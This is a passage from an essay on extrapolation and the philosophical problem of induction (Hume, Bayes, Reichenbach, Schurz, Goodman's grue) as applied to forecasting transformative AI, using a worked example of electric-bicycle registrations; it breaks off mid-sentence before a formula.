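# Extrapolating far beyond the data: the problem of induction and the forecasting of transformative AI

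## What an extrapolation assumes

To extrapolate is to extend a pattern past the range in which anyone has observed it. In an example from the glossary of Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, a demographer uses a population's present size and growth rate to estimate its size a few years on. According to IEEE's reference page *Extrapolation*, the practice dates from the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, when mathematicians fitted polynomials to separate astronomical observations. Forecasters now apply it to artificial intelligence powerful enough to change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. No such AI has ever existed, so any forecast of its arrival has to go well past the data, and the forecast's worth depends on what could justify doing so.

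Extrapolation is a form of inductive inference, which is reasoning from observed cases to unobserved ones. Henderson, in *The Problem of Induction*, gives the example of people who expect a loaf of bread to nourish them because similar-looking bread has done so before. The conclusion of such an inference can be false even if all its premises are true. Adding a true premise can also undermine a good induction, as when they learn that the loaf has been in a damp cupboard for weeks. Unobserved cases can lie in the past as well as the future. John Stuart Mill pointed out in his *System of Logic* (1843) that we believe fire burned before we were born on exactly the same grounds as we believe it will burn tomorrow. An extrapolation can therefore extend beyond the data in time, dose, temperature or size.

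Interpolation estimates a value inside the range of the data, and extrapolation estimates one outside it. Someone who has measured a child's height at six and at eight interpolates to estimate the height at seven and extrapolates to estimate it at sixteen. Southern Methodist University's *Extrapolation* explains that interpolation is usually safer, because extrapolation also assumes that the same relationship continues where there are no observations. With several variables, the edge of the data is harder to find. The University of Texas at Austin's *Extrapolation Beyond the Range of the Data* plots points that form a rough ellipse, with one more point outside it. In a sample of people, a height of 190 centimetres and a weight of 50 kilograms may each be ordinary, even though nobody in the sample has both.

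### A forecast built step by step

Suppose a city keeps a register of electric bicycles, and its yearly counts so far are 100, 200, 400, 800, 1,600, 3,200 and 6,400. An engineer believes the city's charging network will fail once there are 100,000 bicycles, and she wants to know when that will happen.

She first chooses to extrapolate registrations, though she could have chosen the number of bicycles on the road or the electricity they draw. Her choice assumes that registrations are the relevant quantity for the load and that the register has always measured the same thing. A new law making registration compulsory, for example, would raise registrations even if the number of bicycles stayed the same.

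Then she needs a functional form, which is a family of curves such as straight lines or exponentials. A straight line through the last two counts adds 3,200 bicycles a year and reaches 100,000 a little after year 35, while continued doubling reaches it just before year 10. The doubling curve fits all seven counts and the straight line fits only two, but a good fit inside the data doesn't prove that the form holds outside it. The University of Waterloo's *Extrapolation (Theory)* recommends using knowledge of the process, for instance that it is linear, quadratic or exponential, before fitting a curve for extrapolation. The engineer assumes that the growth in her city really does work by multiplication, perhaps because each owner persuades another person to get a bicycle.

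A family of curves has parameters, numbers that pick out one member of it. An exponential has two, a starting value and a doubling time, here 100 bicycles and one year. Real counts don't fall exactly on a curve, so a forecaster usually estimates the parameters by least squares, choosing the values that minimize the sum of the squared gaps between curve and data. In doing so, she assumes that one set of parameters governed all the years she used and will govern the years to come. She also has to decide which years to use. The University of Texas at Austin page illustrates the difficulty of this choice with men's best times in the 100 metres from 2001 to 2009. Extending the trend up to 2006 gives predictions for 2008 and 2009 that are noticeably too slow, while extending the trend from 2008 to 2009 out to 2013 gives times that no one would believe.

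Now she extends the curve. This step takes no work at all, and it contains the largest assumption, that the city will stay in the same regime. A regime is a range of conditions in which the same causes produce the data in the same way. Penn State's *Extrapolation* records a case where the regime changed. Researchers counted colonies on laboratory plates at doses between 0 and 5.80 millilitres per plate, and fitted the line

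colonies = 16.0667 + 1.61576 × dose.

At 11.60 millilitres, twice the top of the range, the line gives 34.8 colonies. The researchers then ran the experiment at that dose and found about 15.1, fewer than the line gives for a dose of zero. They could not have predicted this from the fitted equation. Eurostat accepts extrapolation where present circumstances show no sign of an interruption in a long-established trend, but warns against extending a short-term trend far ahead, because something unforeseen almost always intervenes. The six-year bicycle trend is short enough for this warning to apply.

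Last, the engineer reads off the date at which the curve crosses her threshold of 100,000 bicycles. Ten doublings of 100 make 102,400, so the curve crosses it shortly before year 10. This is a forecast only of the number of bicycles. To forecast that the network will fail then, she also has to assume that it fails at 100,000 bicycles. The register contains no evidence for that assumption, so she must have got the threshold from another source, such as the design of the cables or a city whose network did fail.

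### The logarithmic scale and three growth curves

Equal distances represent equal amounts on an ordinary axis and equal ratios on a logarithmic axis, so on a logarithmic axis the step from 100 to 200 is as long as the step from 3,200 to 6,400. The base-10 logarithm of a number is the power of 10 that equals that number. For the bicycles, this logarithm rises by 0.30 every year.

| Year | Bicycles | Base-10 logarithm |
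|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 200 | 2.30 |
| 2 | 400 | 2.60 |
| 3 | 800 | 2.90 |
| 4 | 1,600 | 3.20 |
| 5 | 3,200 | 3.51 |
| 6 | 6,400 | 3.81 |

A quantity that grows exponentially therefore makes a straight line on this scale, and the steeper the line, the shorter the doubling time. The engineer can make her forecast with a ruler. The logarithm of 100,000 is 5, and the line rises from 2 to 5 in 3 ÷ 0.301, or 9.97, years. Most charts of progress in AI use such a scale, because on an ordinary scale the early years would look flat. The drawback is that the tenth doubling, which adds 51,200 bicycles, takes up no more room on the chart than the first, which added 100.

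Three families of curves recur in forecasts of this kind. In the formulas *N* is the quantity and *t* the time.

Exponential growth multiplies the quantity by the same factor in every equal stretch of time, where *N*₀ is the starting value and *D* the doubling time:

N(t) = N₀ × 2^(t/D)

A logistic curve begins almost exponentially, with doubling time *D*, and levels off at a ceiling *K*, where *A* stands for K/N₀ − 1:

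N(t) = K / (1 + A × 2^(−t/D))

Hyperbolic growth has a growth rate that rises with the quantity itself, so that the curve reaches infinity at a finite date *T*, where *C* is a constant that sets the scale:

N(t) = C / (T − t)

On logarithmic paper the exponential is a straight line, the logistic flattens out, and the hyperbola bends upward. If only 80,000 people in the city will ever want an electric bicycle, the logistic is the right curve and the count never reaches 100,000, though in the early years the engineer might not be able to tell it from an exponential. With a hyperbola, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If *C* is 200 and *T* is 2 years, the quantity is 100 at the start, 200 after a year, 400 after a year and a half, and 800 after a year and three quarters. Infinitely many doublings fit into the two years. No real quantity does this, so a hyperbolic extrapolation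 must fail at some unknown point before *T*.

### Two questions about induction

People who distrust a long extrapolation may have either of two different worries. They may doubt that any inference from the observed to the unobserved is justified, or they may accept that some are but think this one is unsafe. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* opens with both worries, as questions about whether inductive inference is sound reasoning at all and in what circumstances we should trust it.

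The doubt about whether induction is justified comes from David Hume. Inductive inferences seem to rest on what Henderson calls the Uniformity Principle, the assumption that unobserved cases resemble observed ones. Hume argued in 1739 that no reasoning can establish this assumption without being circular. If his argument works, it counts as much against expecting bread to nourish us tomorrow as against a forecast for the year 2100, so it gives no reason to trust the first more than the second. Anyone who dismisses a forecast about AI on Hume's grounds alone should, to be consistent, doubt every other inductive inference equally.

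An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction*, an entry Henderson later rewrote, calls the question of what separates safe inductions from unsafe ones the characterization problem. In its examples, if we see that a few passengers seated on a bus are moving north, we can conclude that all of them are, but if we find that those few were born on prime-numbered days of the month, we learn almost nothing about when the others were born.

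Mill had already noticed that an induction does not simply become safer as the number of agreeing cases grows. If a chemist whose accuracy we trust announces the properties of a new substance, one experiment is enough to convince us that the substance behaves that way everywhere. Yet even if every crow anyone has ever seen is black, we would give up the belief that all crows are black if one reliable witness reported catching a grey one in some unexplored country. Mill sought the explanation in what else we know. Europeans who had seen only white swans were wrong to conclude that all swans are white. They are still right to reject the old report of men whose heads grow beneath their shoulders, because wider experience shows that the colours of animals vary a good deal and the plan of their bodies hardly at all.

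Mill's answer is itself an induction, from many kinds of animals to the next, so it will not persuade anyone who shares Hume's doubt. Mill's inquiry is still more useful to a forecaster than Hume's, because it makes the safety of an inference depend on facts about its subject, which the forecaster can investigate. Mill added in a footnote that the uniformity need not cover all of nature, and that predictions about the planets would stand even if the weather were pure chance. By the same reasoning, the long success of astronomical prediction gives no reason to trust a curve of bicycle registrations.

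### Why transformative AI is a hard case

In a 2016 post for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, Holden Karnofsky defined transformative AI roughly as AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, or larger. He also gave more specific conditions, any one of which would be enough. AI systems could do all the work of human scientists, unaided, in developing a technology that drives such a transition. They could perform, at about the cost of human labour, the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016 or earned more than half of its wages. Or an AI technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, could itself drive the transition.

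Readers tend to underrate how large a change "transformative AI" refers to. Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, complained that most people took the phrase to mean something like the "fourth industrial revolution" of business talk. To correct them, he charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being over recorded history. The change that followed the Industrial Revolution was far larger than the effects of the Black Death and both world wars on the same measures. Even so, the threshold is vague, and a forecaster cannot say exactly how much change would meet it. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) objects that it is far from obvious what it would mean for advances in AI to bring about change "comparable to the industrial revolution".

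Choosing a quantity to extrapolate is no easier. In his 2021 essay *Are we "trending toward" transformative AI?*, Karnofsky contrasted the problem with forecasting when the world's population will reach 10 billion. People can estimate population directly and know it is growing, so they can simply extend the trend. No such number existed for how transformative AI had become. Karnofsky imagined a chart on which a line of "AI impressiveness" climbs until it crosses a level marked for transformative AI, and thought experts would argue over any definition of the vertical axis. One reason was that AI had not passed through the stages of a human education. Machines played chess at a superhuman level in 1997, long before they could reliably tell a photograph of a dog from one of a cat.

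He got around this by extrapolating an underlying factor that changes regularly, such as the size and cost of AI models, and arguing separately that transformative AI becomes likely when that factor reaches some level. He compared this to heating water on a stove. The water isn't bubbling yet, but its temperature has risen from 70° to 150° Fahrenheit, and it will boil at 212°. Similarly, hospitals were not yet full in early 2020, but people who extended the curve of COVID-19 cases could see that they might fill up.

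The analogy describes the method fairly and also shows where it is weakest. We know that water boils at 212° because people have measured it many times, and hospitals had filled up in earlier epidemics. In these cases we know the threshold from past instances and only need to extend the trend. Transformative AI has no past instances. Karnofsky describes it as AI that does the work of scientists unaided, or the jobs that pay half the world's wages. Nothing like this is in the data, so the data can't show the level of any underlying factor at which such AI would appear. A forecaster has to get that level from an argument about what the AI would need.

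An error in the threshold shifts the forecast date more when the doubling time is longer. A threshold set ten times too low makes the date 3.3 doublings too early, because a quantity takes that many doublings to grow tenfold. Even if the trend held exactly, the error would be a little over three years for the bicycles and thirty-three years for a quantity that doubled every ten years.

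## Hume's argument and the main replies

Forecasters of transformative AI have no past instances to reason from. David Hume argued that past instances, however many we have, give us no reason to expect the next case to be like them. Philosophers have been answering him since the eighteenth century, and some of their replies are good. But even the good ones mostly defend induction in general or over the long run, which is not enough to justify extrapolating far beyond the data.

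### Hume's dilemma

Henderson reconstructs the argument as eight premises about inferences such as "all the bread of this kind that people have eaten was nourishing, so the next loaf of this kind will be nourishing":

1. Every argument is either demonstrative, meaning that it proceeds by reason alone, or probable, meaning that it draws on experience.
2. The inference about bread presupposes the Uniformity Principle.
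3. A demonstrative argument establishes only conclusions whose denial is a contradiction.
4. Denying the Uniformity Principle is not a contradiction.
5. Any probable argument for the Uniformity Principle presupposes the Uniformity Principle.
6. An argument for a principle may not presuppose that same principle.
7. If there is no argument for the Uniformity Principle, then no chain of reasoning leads from premises to conclusion in an inference that presupposes it.
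8. If no chain of reasoning leads from its premises to its conclusion, an inference is not justified.

The third and fourth premises rule out a demonstrative argument for the Uniformity Principle, and the fifth and sixth rule out a probable one. There is no other kind of argument, so the inference about bread has no justification.

Hume thought nature could change without contradiction because we can imagine it changing. He held that whatever we can clearly conceive is possible in *Of the inference from the impression to the idea*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739). He gave examples in *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding*, the matching section of his *Enquiry* (1748). We can picture something that falls from the clouds and looks like snow but tastes of salt or burns like fire. The statement that the sun will not rise tomorrow makes as much sense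 as saying that it will.

The charge of circularity applies to the most natural defence of induction, that it has always worked. Past success is evidence about the future only if the future resembles the past, which is the point in dispute. In the *Treatise* Hume also considered a subtler defence, that bread has a hidden power to nourish, which explains why the next loaf will nourish us too. He answered that experience shows at most that the loaves people ate had this power when they ate them. Concluding that another loaf has it because it looks the same requires a further inference from the observed to the unobserved, which needs its own justification, and so on without end. The same objection applies to forecasters who have found the mechanism behind a trend, since they still assume that the mechanism will keep working.

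Hume did not want people to give up induction. He wrote in the *Enquiry* that he was quite satisfied as an agent, but as a philosopher he wanted to know what the inference rested on. His explanation was custom, or habit. After seeing flame and heat together many times, we can't help expecting heat when we see a flame. A child who has touched a lit candle keeps away from candles without working through any argument. Custom also explains why repetition matters. Hume observed that we can learn as much by reasoning about one circle as about every circle in the universe, but nobody who had seen only one body move after a push could infer that all bodies do.

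Scholars disagree about how sceptical Hume's conclusion is. Henderson reports that Don Garrett and David Owen read Hume as making a psychological claim, that we do not reach our expectations by reasoning, rather than denying that they have any justification. Hume even thought that custom, as an instinct, might lead us into fewer errors than slow and fallible reasoning would. On either reading, custom explains why we expect a line on a chart to continue, but gives no measure of how far along the line we should trust that expectation.

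### Laws as the best explanation

Immanuel Kant replied that reason alone can establish some truths that can be denied without contradiction. He argued that we could not have experience without certain concepts, including causation. Even if he was right, the engineer who knows that bicycle registrations have causes still does not know what those causes will do next year.

Later philosophers tried to show by reason alone that an inductive conclusion is probable, if not certain. David Armstrong, Laurence BonJour and John Foster relied on inference to the best explanation, the rule that the hypothesis which best explains the evidence is probably true. They held that this rule differs from ordinary induction and needs no support from experience. Henderson describes their argument in two steps. First, if a coin keeps landing heads, luck becomes less and less plausible, and we should conclude that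 something about the coin makes it do so. Saying that the coin always lands heads would only describe the pattern, so the explanation has to be a law or tendency that involves real necessity. Second, the best such explanation gives the coin a chance of heads equal to the share of heads so far, and this chance also applies to future tosses.

The difficulty is that a law holding only in the observed period would account for every toss so far just as well. Foster replied that such a law would be more mysterious than one that holds at all times, but a sceptic can ask why the less mysterious law should be more likely to be true. Gilbert Harman's view that inductions are special cases of inference to the best explanation raises a different problem. If he was right, the defence uses induction to support induction.

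Foster's reply has some force for gravity. It has much less for a social or technical trend, because the best explanation of such a trend often implies that it will last only for a limited period. If electric bicycles multiply because owners persuade other people to buy one, the doubling must stop when few people are left to persuade. Looking for an explanation is still worthwhile for the engineer, because it helps her judge how far to extend her curve, and she may well conclude that she should stop sooner.

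### Probability and samples

Thomas Bayes and Pierre-Simon Laplace worked on the problem of reasoning from a sample to its source. Suppose an urn contains white and black balls in an unknown proportion, and someone draws balls one at a time, putting each back before the next draw. A Bayesian gives every possible proportion a prior and then applies Bayes' rule, where *H* is a hypothesis about the urn and *E* is the evidence of the draws:

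P(H given E) = P(E given H) × P(H) / P(E)

Bayes' rule raises the probability of the proportions of white balls that made the draws likely and lowers the others. If every proportion has the same prior probability, then after 90 white balls in 100 draws, the probability that the next ball is white is about 0.89, by the rule of succession. This calculation is mathematics, so at first it looks like the demonstrative argument that Hume thought impossible.

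Henderson identifies the assumptions that the calculation needs besides the rules of probability. One is the prior. Laplace defended equal priors by the Principle of Indifference, under which we give equal probabilities to hypotheses when we have no reason to favour any of them. But the answer depends on how we divide up the possibilities. Suppose all we know of a trend is that its doubling time is between one and three years. If we spread our probability evenly over doubling times, there is a 50% chance that the quantity doubles in less than two years. But we could also describe the same possibilities as growth rates between one third of a doubling and one doubling a year. If we spread our probability evenly over those rates, the chance is 75%. Most philosophers have given up looking for a prior that can be derived from reason alone.

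The other assumption is that observations of the world are like draws from one urn. Bruno de Finetti showed that this amounts to treating the observations as exchangeable, which means that their order makes no difference to their joint probability. White then black, for example, is as probable as black then white. He proved that anyone who treats an infinite sequence of observations as exchangeable must reason as though they were independent draws from an urn of unknown composition. Exchangeability is therefore a precise version of the assumption that the unobserved resembles the observed.

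Counts that follow a trend are not exchangeable, because their order matters. In reverse, the engineer's series of 100, 200, 400 and so on would show halving instead of doubling. She could treat the yearly growth factors as exchangeable, since each is 2, and the mathematics would then make her confident of further doubling. But she would be assuming that a year in which half the city owns an electric bicycle is like a year in which almost nobody does. Her case fits Colin Howson's view that inductive reasoning is sound given appropriate premises. Bayes' rule keeps her forecast consistent with her assumptions but cannot supply them.

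Donald Williams, in 1947, and later David Stove tried to justify induction without a prior. They started from the fact that most large samples closely match the population they come from. For example, if half of the balls in a very large urn are white, about 96% of all possible samples of 100 balls contain between 40 and 60 white ones. They concluded that the particular sample we have drawn probably matches its population too, so we can infer the colours in the urn from the colours in the sample.

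Ian Hacking found a shift of meaning in the last step. The mathematics shows that someone who always says "my sample matches" will usually be right, but it doesn't follow that the statement is credible about every particular sample, whatever colours it contains. To judge a particular sample, we still need a prior probability for each urn. Other critics objected that the argument works only for randomly drawn samples. Its defenders answered that we may treat a sample as representative unless we have reason to think that the way we drew it favoured certain individuals. For a long extrapolation we usually do have such a reason, because all the data come from one end of the timeline. If the quantity has been changing throughout, we also know already that one stretch of years can differ from another.

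### Circular support, ordinary standards and falsification

James Van Cleve and David Papineau accept that the case for induction is circular but deny that this makes it worthless. They distinguish an argument that includes its conclusion among its premises from one that uses the rule it supports. Suppose the rule is that if most observed cases have some property, we may infer that most cases have it. Most inferences made with this rule have succeeded, so by the same rule we may infer that most inferences made with it succeed. No premise of this argument states that the rule is reliable. Van Cleve adds that a person can form justified beliefs with a reliable rule without first showing that it is reliable.

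Deduction is in a similar position, because an argument can't persuade someone who refuses to use the rule of inference it depends on. In a Lewis Carroll dialogue that Henderson retells, a tortoise accepts *p*, and accepts that *p* implies *q*, but will not infer *q*. Achilles gets him to accept the rule of inference as an extra premise, but the tortoise still won't draw the conclusion.

The objection is that bad rules can support themselves in the same way. A counterinductivist expects the opposite of whatever has usually happened. Counterinduction has usually failed, so by its own rule it will now succeed. Papineau concedes that his argument would not persuade a counterinductivist or a sceptic, and regards the argument as a check that our beliefs fit together. Forecasters can make some use of this check by asking how often inferences like theirs have proved correct. But most of the successful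 inductions that people remember are short ones, about the next loaf or the next morning. Anyone who infers from these that predictions a century ahead are reliable is extrapolating again, from short forecasts to long ones.

P. F. Strawson argued in 1952 that the demand for a general justification of induction made no sense. We can ask whether a particular act is legal by consulting the law, but we can't ask whether the whole legal system is legal, because there is no further law to consult. Similarly, he thought, we can ask whether a particular induction meets our standards of evidence, but proportioning belief to the evidence is what "being reasonable" means. BonJour objected that this doesn't tell us whether our inductive conclusions are likely to be true, which is what we wanted to know. Strawson himself granted that whether induction will continue to succeed is a separate question about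 the facts, so his reply doesn't resolve Hume's doubt about the future.

Strawson's account of the ordinary standards bears on long extrapolations. He said that a generalization has stronger evidence behind it when more cases support it and when those cases come from more varied conditions. A trend may have hundreds of instances but little variety if they all come from one range of conditions. A forecast that goes outside that range is weaker by these standards, but a forecaster cannot use them to work out how much weaker it is, or which differences in circumstances matter.

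Karl Popper accepted Hume's argument and denied that science needs induction. In his account, scientists propose bold conjectures, deduce predictions from them, and reject the conjectures whose predictions fail. This requires only deduction, since a false prediction refutes the hypothesis that implied it. Wesley Salmon objected that deduction alone is not enough for making decisions, because many conflicting hypotheses remain unrefuted at any time and deduction gives no reason to act on one rather than another. Popper said that some hypotheses are better corroborated than others by the tests they have passed, but treating corroboration as a reason to rely on a hypothesis in future seems to require induction.

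The objection is especially damaging for forecasts, because the hypothesis that growth will keep doubling and the hypothesis that it will level off at a high ceiling can both survive every test so far and still differ enormously about the year 2100. Popper does offer advice on how to state a long forecast. If forecasters say what it implies for the next two or three years, other people can find out early if it is wrong, although passing those tests would not show that it is right.

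### Reichenbach's wager

Hans Reichenbach also thought Hume's argument was unanswerable, but in 1938 he proposed a weaker kind of justification for induction. He compared us to a doctor who knows that only an operation could save a patient, but doesn't know whether it will. If induction will succeed whenever success is possible, we have a reason to use it without knowing that it will succeed.

He made this exact by taking the aim of induction to be finding the limit of a relative frequency. Let *f*ₙ be the share of successes in the first *n* observations. The sequence has a limit *p* if, for any margin of error, *f*ₙ eventually stays within that margin of *p*. Under the straight rule, we posit at every stage that the limit equals the frequency observed so far. These posits are the frequencies *f*ₙ themselves, so they converge to the limit if there is one, and no method can find a limit that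 doesn't exist.

The proof is correct, but it puts no bound on how many observations are needed before the posits become accurate. If 1,000 failures are followed by successes forever, the limiting frequency of success is 1. The straight rule posits 0 for the first 1,000 observations, reaches 0.5 after 2,000, and exceeds 0.9 only after 10,000. A longer initial run of failures would delay accurate posits by as much as we like. BonJour and Salmon both raised this objection, because all our actual predictions are made in the short run.

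Because of the same weakness, the argument also supports rival rules. Reichenbach saw that if we add to the observed frequency any correction that shrinks to zero, the resulting rule converges on the same limit. The correction can be as large as we like for the first million observations, so for any finite body of data, we can find a convergent rule that yields almost any posit we choose. Reichenbach preferred the straight rule because it was the simplest to handle and, he claimed, carried the smallest risk. Kevin Kelly and others developed the approach into formal learning theory, which also compares how quickly methods reach the truth and how often they change their answer before they do. Kelly argues that a preference for simpler hypotheses leads to the truth with the fewest changes of mind. That result, too, holds only relative to a given set of hypotheses and possible data, and it does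 not show whether the answer at a particular stage is close to the truth.

Reichenbach's wager also assumes, as Marc Lange pointed out, that nothing is lost by trying. Reichenbach compared the inductivist to a man fishing in an unexplored part of the sea, who might as well cast his net. But a government that reorganizes its economy around a forecast for 2060 has a good deal to lose if the forecast is wrong. The arrival of transformative AI is also a single event, so there may be no series of similar events whose frequency could settle to a limit.

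### Schurz's meta-induction

Reichenbach considered whether a soothsayer might predict better than any inductivist, and answered that we would still need induction to recognize this from the soothsayer's record. Gerhard Schurz developed this answer into a theory that distinguishes object-induction, which extends patterns in events, from meta-induction, which applies induction to the records of competing methods of prediction. In *Meta-Induction* (2020), he notes that object-induction cannot be proved to be the best of all methods, but claims that meta-induction is provably optimal among the methods whose predictions are accessible. *The Optimality of Meta-Induction* (UC Irvine, 2024), the abstract of a talk by Schurz, concedes to Hume that induction cannot be shown to be reliable without circularity. Optimality is a weaker property than reliability, because in a world hostile to induction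 every method may do badly, including the optimal one.

The simplest meta-inductive strategy imitates whichever method has the best record so far. This can work badly if two methods take turns in the lead and the leader always fails on the next round. Schurz's *The Meta-inductivist's Winning Strategy in the Prediction Game* (2008) therefore considers strategies that combine several methods. In the version now central to his theory, the forecaster predicts a weighted average of the accessible forecasts. Each method is weighted in proportion to its attractivity, the amount by which its success rate exceeds the forecaster's own, and methods that have done no better than the forecaster get no weight. Suppose the forecaster's success rate is 0.70 and three methods have rates of 0.80, 0.75 and 0.60. Their attractivities are 0.10, 0.05 and zero, so in the next prediction the forecaster gives two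 thirds of the weight to the first method, one third to the second and none to the last.

The optimality result is that, for any finite set of accessible methods and any sequence of events whatever, the success rate of this strategy converges to the highest success rate among those methods. The speed of convergence comes from a bound on regret, which is the total loss the forecaster has suffered minus the total loss of a given method. Suppose forecasts and outcomes are numbers between 0 and 1, and the loss on each round is the distance between them. With *m* methods and *n* scored rounds,

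average regret per round ≤ √(m/n)

The proof tracks the sum of the squares of the forecaster's positive regrets towards the methods. The loss of a weighted average is never greater than the weighted average of the losses, and the weights are proportional to the positive regrets. In each round, then, the changes in the regrets, weighted by the positive regrets, add up to zero or less. The sum of squares can therefore increase only by the square of each method's change in regret, which is at most 1. With *m* methods, it grows by at most *m* per round and is at most *mn* after *n* rounds. No single regret can exceed the square root of *mn*, and dividing by *n* gives the bound.

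With five methods, the forecaster is guaranteed to come within 0.1 of the best one after 500 rounds. After 20 rounds the bound is 0.5, which is weak on a scale from 0 to 1, and after one round it is about 2.2, which rules out nothing. These are worst-case bounds, and a forecaster may do much better. But a forecast for 2100 counts as only one round, and nobody can score it before 2100. Methods that have made nearly the same predictions so far get nearly the same weights, even if their predictions for the distant future differ greatly.

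Schurz adds a second step to justify ordinary induction. Object-inductive methods have been much more successful than the alternatives, so meta-induction now favours them. He argues that this is not circular, because the case for meta-induction does not depend on experience. Tom Sterkenburg objects that the theorem justifies following the meta-inductive strategy, which would drop object-induction if it began to fail. The theorem supports at most using object-induction for the next prediction, and only if object-induction has so much of the weight that the two strategies give almost the same answer. This seriously restricts long extrapolations, because the forecaster has to commit now to predictions many steps ahead.

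David Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorems raise a further doubt. If every possible sequence of zeros and ones is equally probable, then half of the continuations of any past sequence begin with a zero and half with a one, so every method of prediction is expected to be wrong half the time. This is consistent with Schurz's theorem, since a strategy can match the best available method even when that method is no better than guessing. Wolpert also argued that Schurz's account favours a prior under which induction does well. Schurz (2023), in *Meta-induction as a solution to the no free lunch theorem*, replies that meta-induction is not tied to any particular prior. He seems to be right about the regret bound, whose proof uses no probabilities. But the bound only limits how much worse a forecaster does than the best available method, so if every method for predicting when transformative AI will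 arrive is poor, a forecaster who combines them optimally can still be far from the truth.

### Tomorrow's sunrise and the year 2100

Of these replies, Schurz's is the most exact about what it justifies, but it justifies least when a forecast is long and no one can score it. Hume's argument is still no stronger against long forecasts than against short ones, since predicting tomorrow's sunrise and extending an economic trend to 2100 both presuppose the Uniformity Principle.

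Yet it is reasonable to be far more confident of the sunrise than of the forecast for 2100. Henderson gives an example that helps to show why. A person may have been under 40 on every birthday so far, but this is no reason to expect them to be under 40 on the next one. The pattern breaks at the fortieth birthday without any change in the course of nature. Some philosophers, including John Norton, conclude that each induction depends on particular facts about its subject rather than on one general principle. Whether or not they are right, something other than Hume's argument must explain why the forecast is weaker.

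## Many patterns fit the same data

A long forecast is less safe partly because the same observations always fit more than one pattern. Patterns that fit every case so far can differ on the next one, and the Uniformity Principle gives us no way to choose between them. The American philosopher Nelson Goodman made this difficulty precise in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1954) and called it the new riddle of induction.

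The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* explains that Goodman considered Hume's old problem a pseudo-problem. We justify a deduction by showing that it follows a valid rule, and we accept the rule because it agrees with the deductions we find valid. Goodman thought we could justify induction in the same way and could not ask for more. The remaining task was to find the rules. They can't simply count every instance of a generalization as support for it. If one piece of copper conducts electricity, we have some reason to think that all copper does, but if one man in a room is a third son, we have no reason to think that all the men in the room are. The two inferences have the same form, so the form can't be what makes the first one good.

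### Green and grue

Goodman's main example uses an invented word, "grue", whose definition mentions some future time *t*:

An object is grue if and only if it is either green and examined before *t*, or blue and not examined before *t*.

Nothing has to change colour to be grue. A green emerald that someone examines today is grue and will always be green. An emerald that nobody examines before *t* is grue only if it is blue.

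Suppose gemologists have examined 1,000 emeralds, all of them green. Since *t* is still in the future, all 1,000 are also grue. The hypotheses that all emeralds are green and that all emeralds are grue therefore each have 1,000 instances and no counterexamples. Yet the first implies that an emerald examined after *t* will be green, and the second that it will be blue. We could define as many such words as we like by choosing other times or colours, and each would lead to its own prediction. Speaks (2006), in lecture notes titled *Goodman's new riddle of induction*, remarks that assuming nature to be uniform seems only to make the problem worse. After *t*, emeralds cannot stay uniform both in being green and in being grue.

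Goodman called predicates like "green" projectible. Almost everyone agrees that "grue" is not projectible, and the disagreement is about why.

Many people first object that the definition of "grue" mentions a time. Rudolf Carnap proposed in 1947 that only purely qualitative predicates, whose definitions mention no particular time or place, are fit for induction. Goodman answered with a second word. An object is "bleen" if someone examines it before *t* and it is blue, or if nobody does and it is green. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would need a definition that mentions a time to learn our word "green". An object is green if someone examines it before *t* and it is grue, or if nobody does and it is bleen. The two languages are symmetrical, so Carnap's test gives opposite results depending on which one we start from.

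Banning hypotheses that mention times would also exclude some sensible forecasts. If registration of electric bicycles becomes compulsory next January, the engineer should expect a jump then, and her hypothesis has to mention the date.

### What makes a predicate projectible

Goodman's own answer was entrenchment. People have used "green" in many more past predictions than "grue", so "green" is better entrenched. When two hypotheses have equally good records but conflict, the one with the better entrenched predicate overrides the other. Goodman calls a hypothesis projectible if it has some positive instances, no counterexamples and some unexamined cases, and every conflicting hypothesis is overridden. If two conflicting hypotheses meet the first three conditions and neither is overridden, both are nonprojectible.

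This gives the right answer about emeralds, but it describes our habits without explaining why they should lead to true predictions. It resembles Hume's appeal to custom, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. It also gives little help with trends. Demographers have used both exponential and logistic curves since the nineteenth century, so both are well entrenched. If both fit a series of counts within measurement error, Goodman's definitions don't determine which one to use for the forecast. A newly invented measure of progress has hardly any entrenchment of its own, though Goodman allowed a new predicate to inherit some from an older one.

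W. V. Quine proposed in his 1969 essay "Natural Kinds" that projectible predicates pick out kinds, groups of things that are genuinely similar. Two green emeralds are more alike than a green one and a blue one, even if all three stones are grue. He thought we are born with a sense of similarity, and that natural selection explains why it works. Animals that grouped things in misleading ways made bad predictions and tended to die before reproducing. Science then improves on the inborn groupings, as when zoologists stopped counting whales as fish.

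Quine's account has the advantage that it refers to the world as well as to our language. But natural selection has only worked on cases before *t*, where "green" and "grue" agree, so animals that grouped things by grueness would have survived just as well until now. Selection also shaped our sense of similarity through the things our ancestors met, such as food and predators, and gave us no sense of whether a year in which 5% of a city's residents own an electric bicycle is relevantly like one in which 80% do.

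In his 1975 article "Grue", Frank Jackson argued that the problem lies in how the observed cases differ from the unobserved ones, not in the predicate. Every lobster served in a restaurant is red, but we shouldn't conclude that the lobsters in the sea are red, because we know that the served ones would not be red if nobody had cooked them. Jackson's general condition applies when all the observed cases share a feature that the unobserved cases lack. We should not extend a property to the unobserved cases if we know that the observed ones would have lacked the property without that feature.

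Someone examined all the emeralds in the gemologists' records before *t*. If nobody had, they would still have been green, so they would not have been grue. We may therefore expect unexamined emeralds to be green but not grue. This answer depends on knowing that looking at an emerald doesn't affect its colour. Someone who believed that unexamined emeralds are blue would say that our 1,000 would have been blue, and therefore still grue, if nobody had examined them. So Jackson's condition can't persuade a determined user of "grue", and it doesn't answer Hume.

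For a forecaster, though, it is the most useful of these replies, because it can be applied to a trend. Very few people owned an electric bicycle in any of the seven years the engineer's register covers. She can ask whether registrations would still have doubled in those years if half the city had already owned one. If registrations grow by persuasion, they would not have, and she is not justified in extending the doubling to that level of ownership. To answer the question, she has to know what makes registrations grow.

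### Infinitely many curves

The riddle applies to curves as well as to colours. The engineer's seven counts lie on the doubling curve, but they also lie on every curve of this form, whatever number we choose for *c*:

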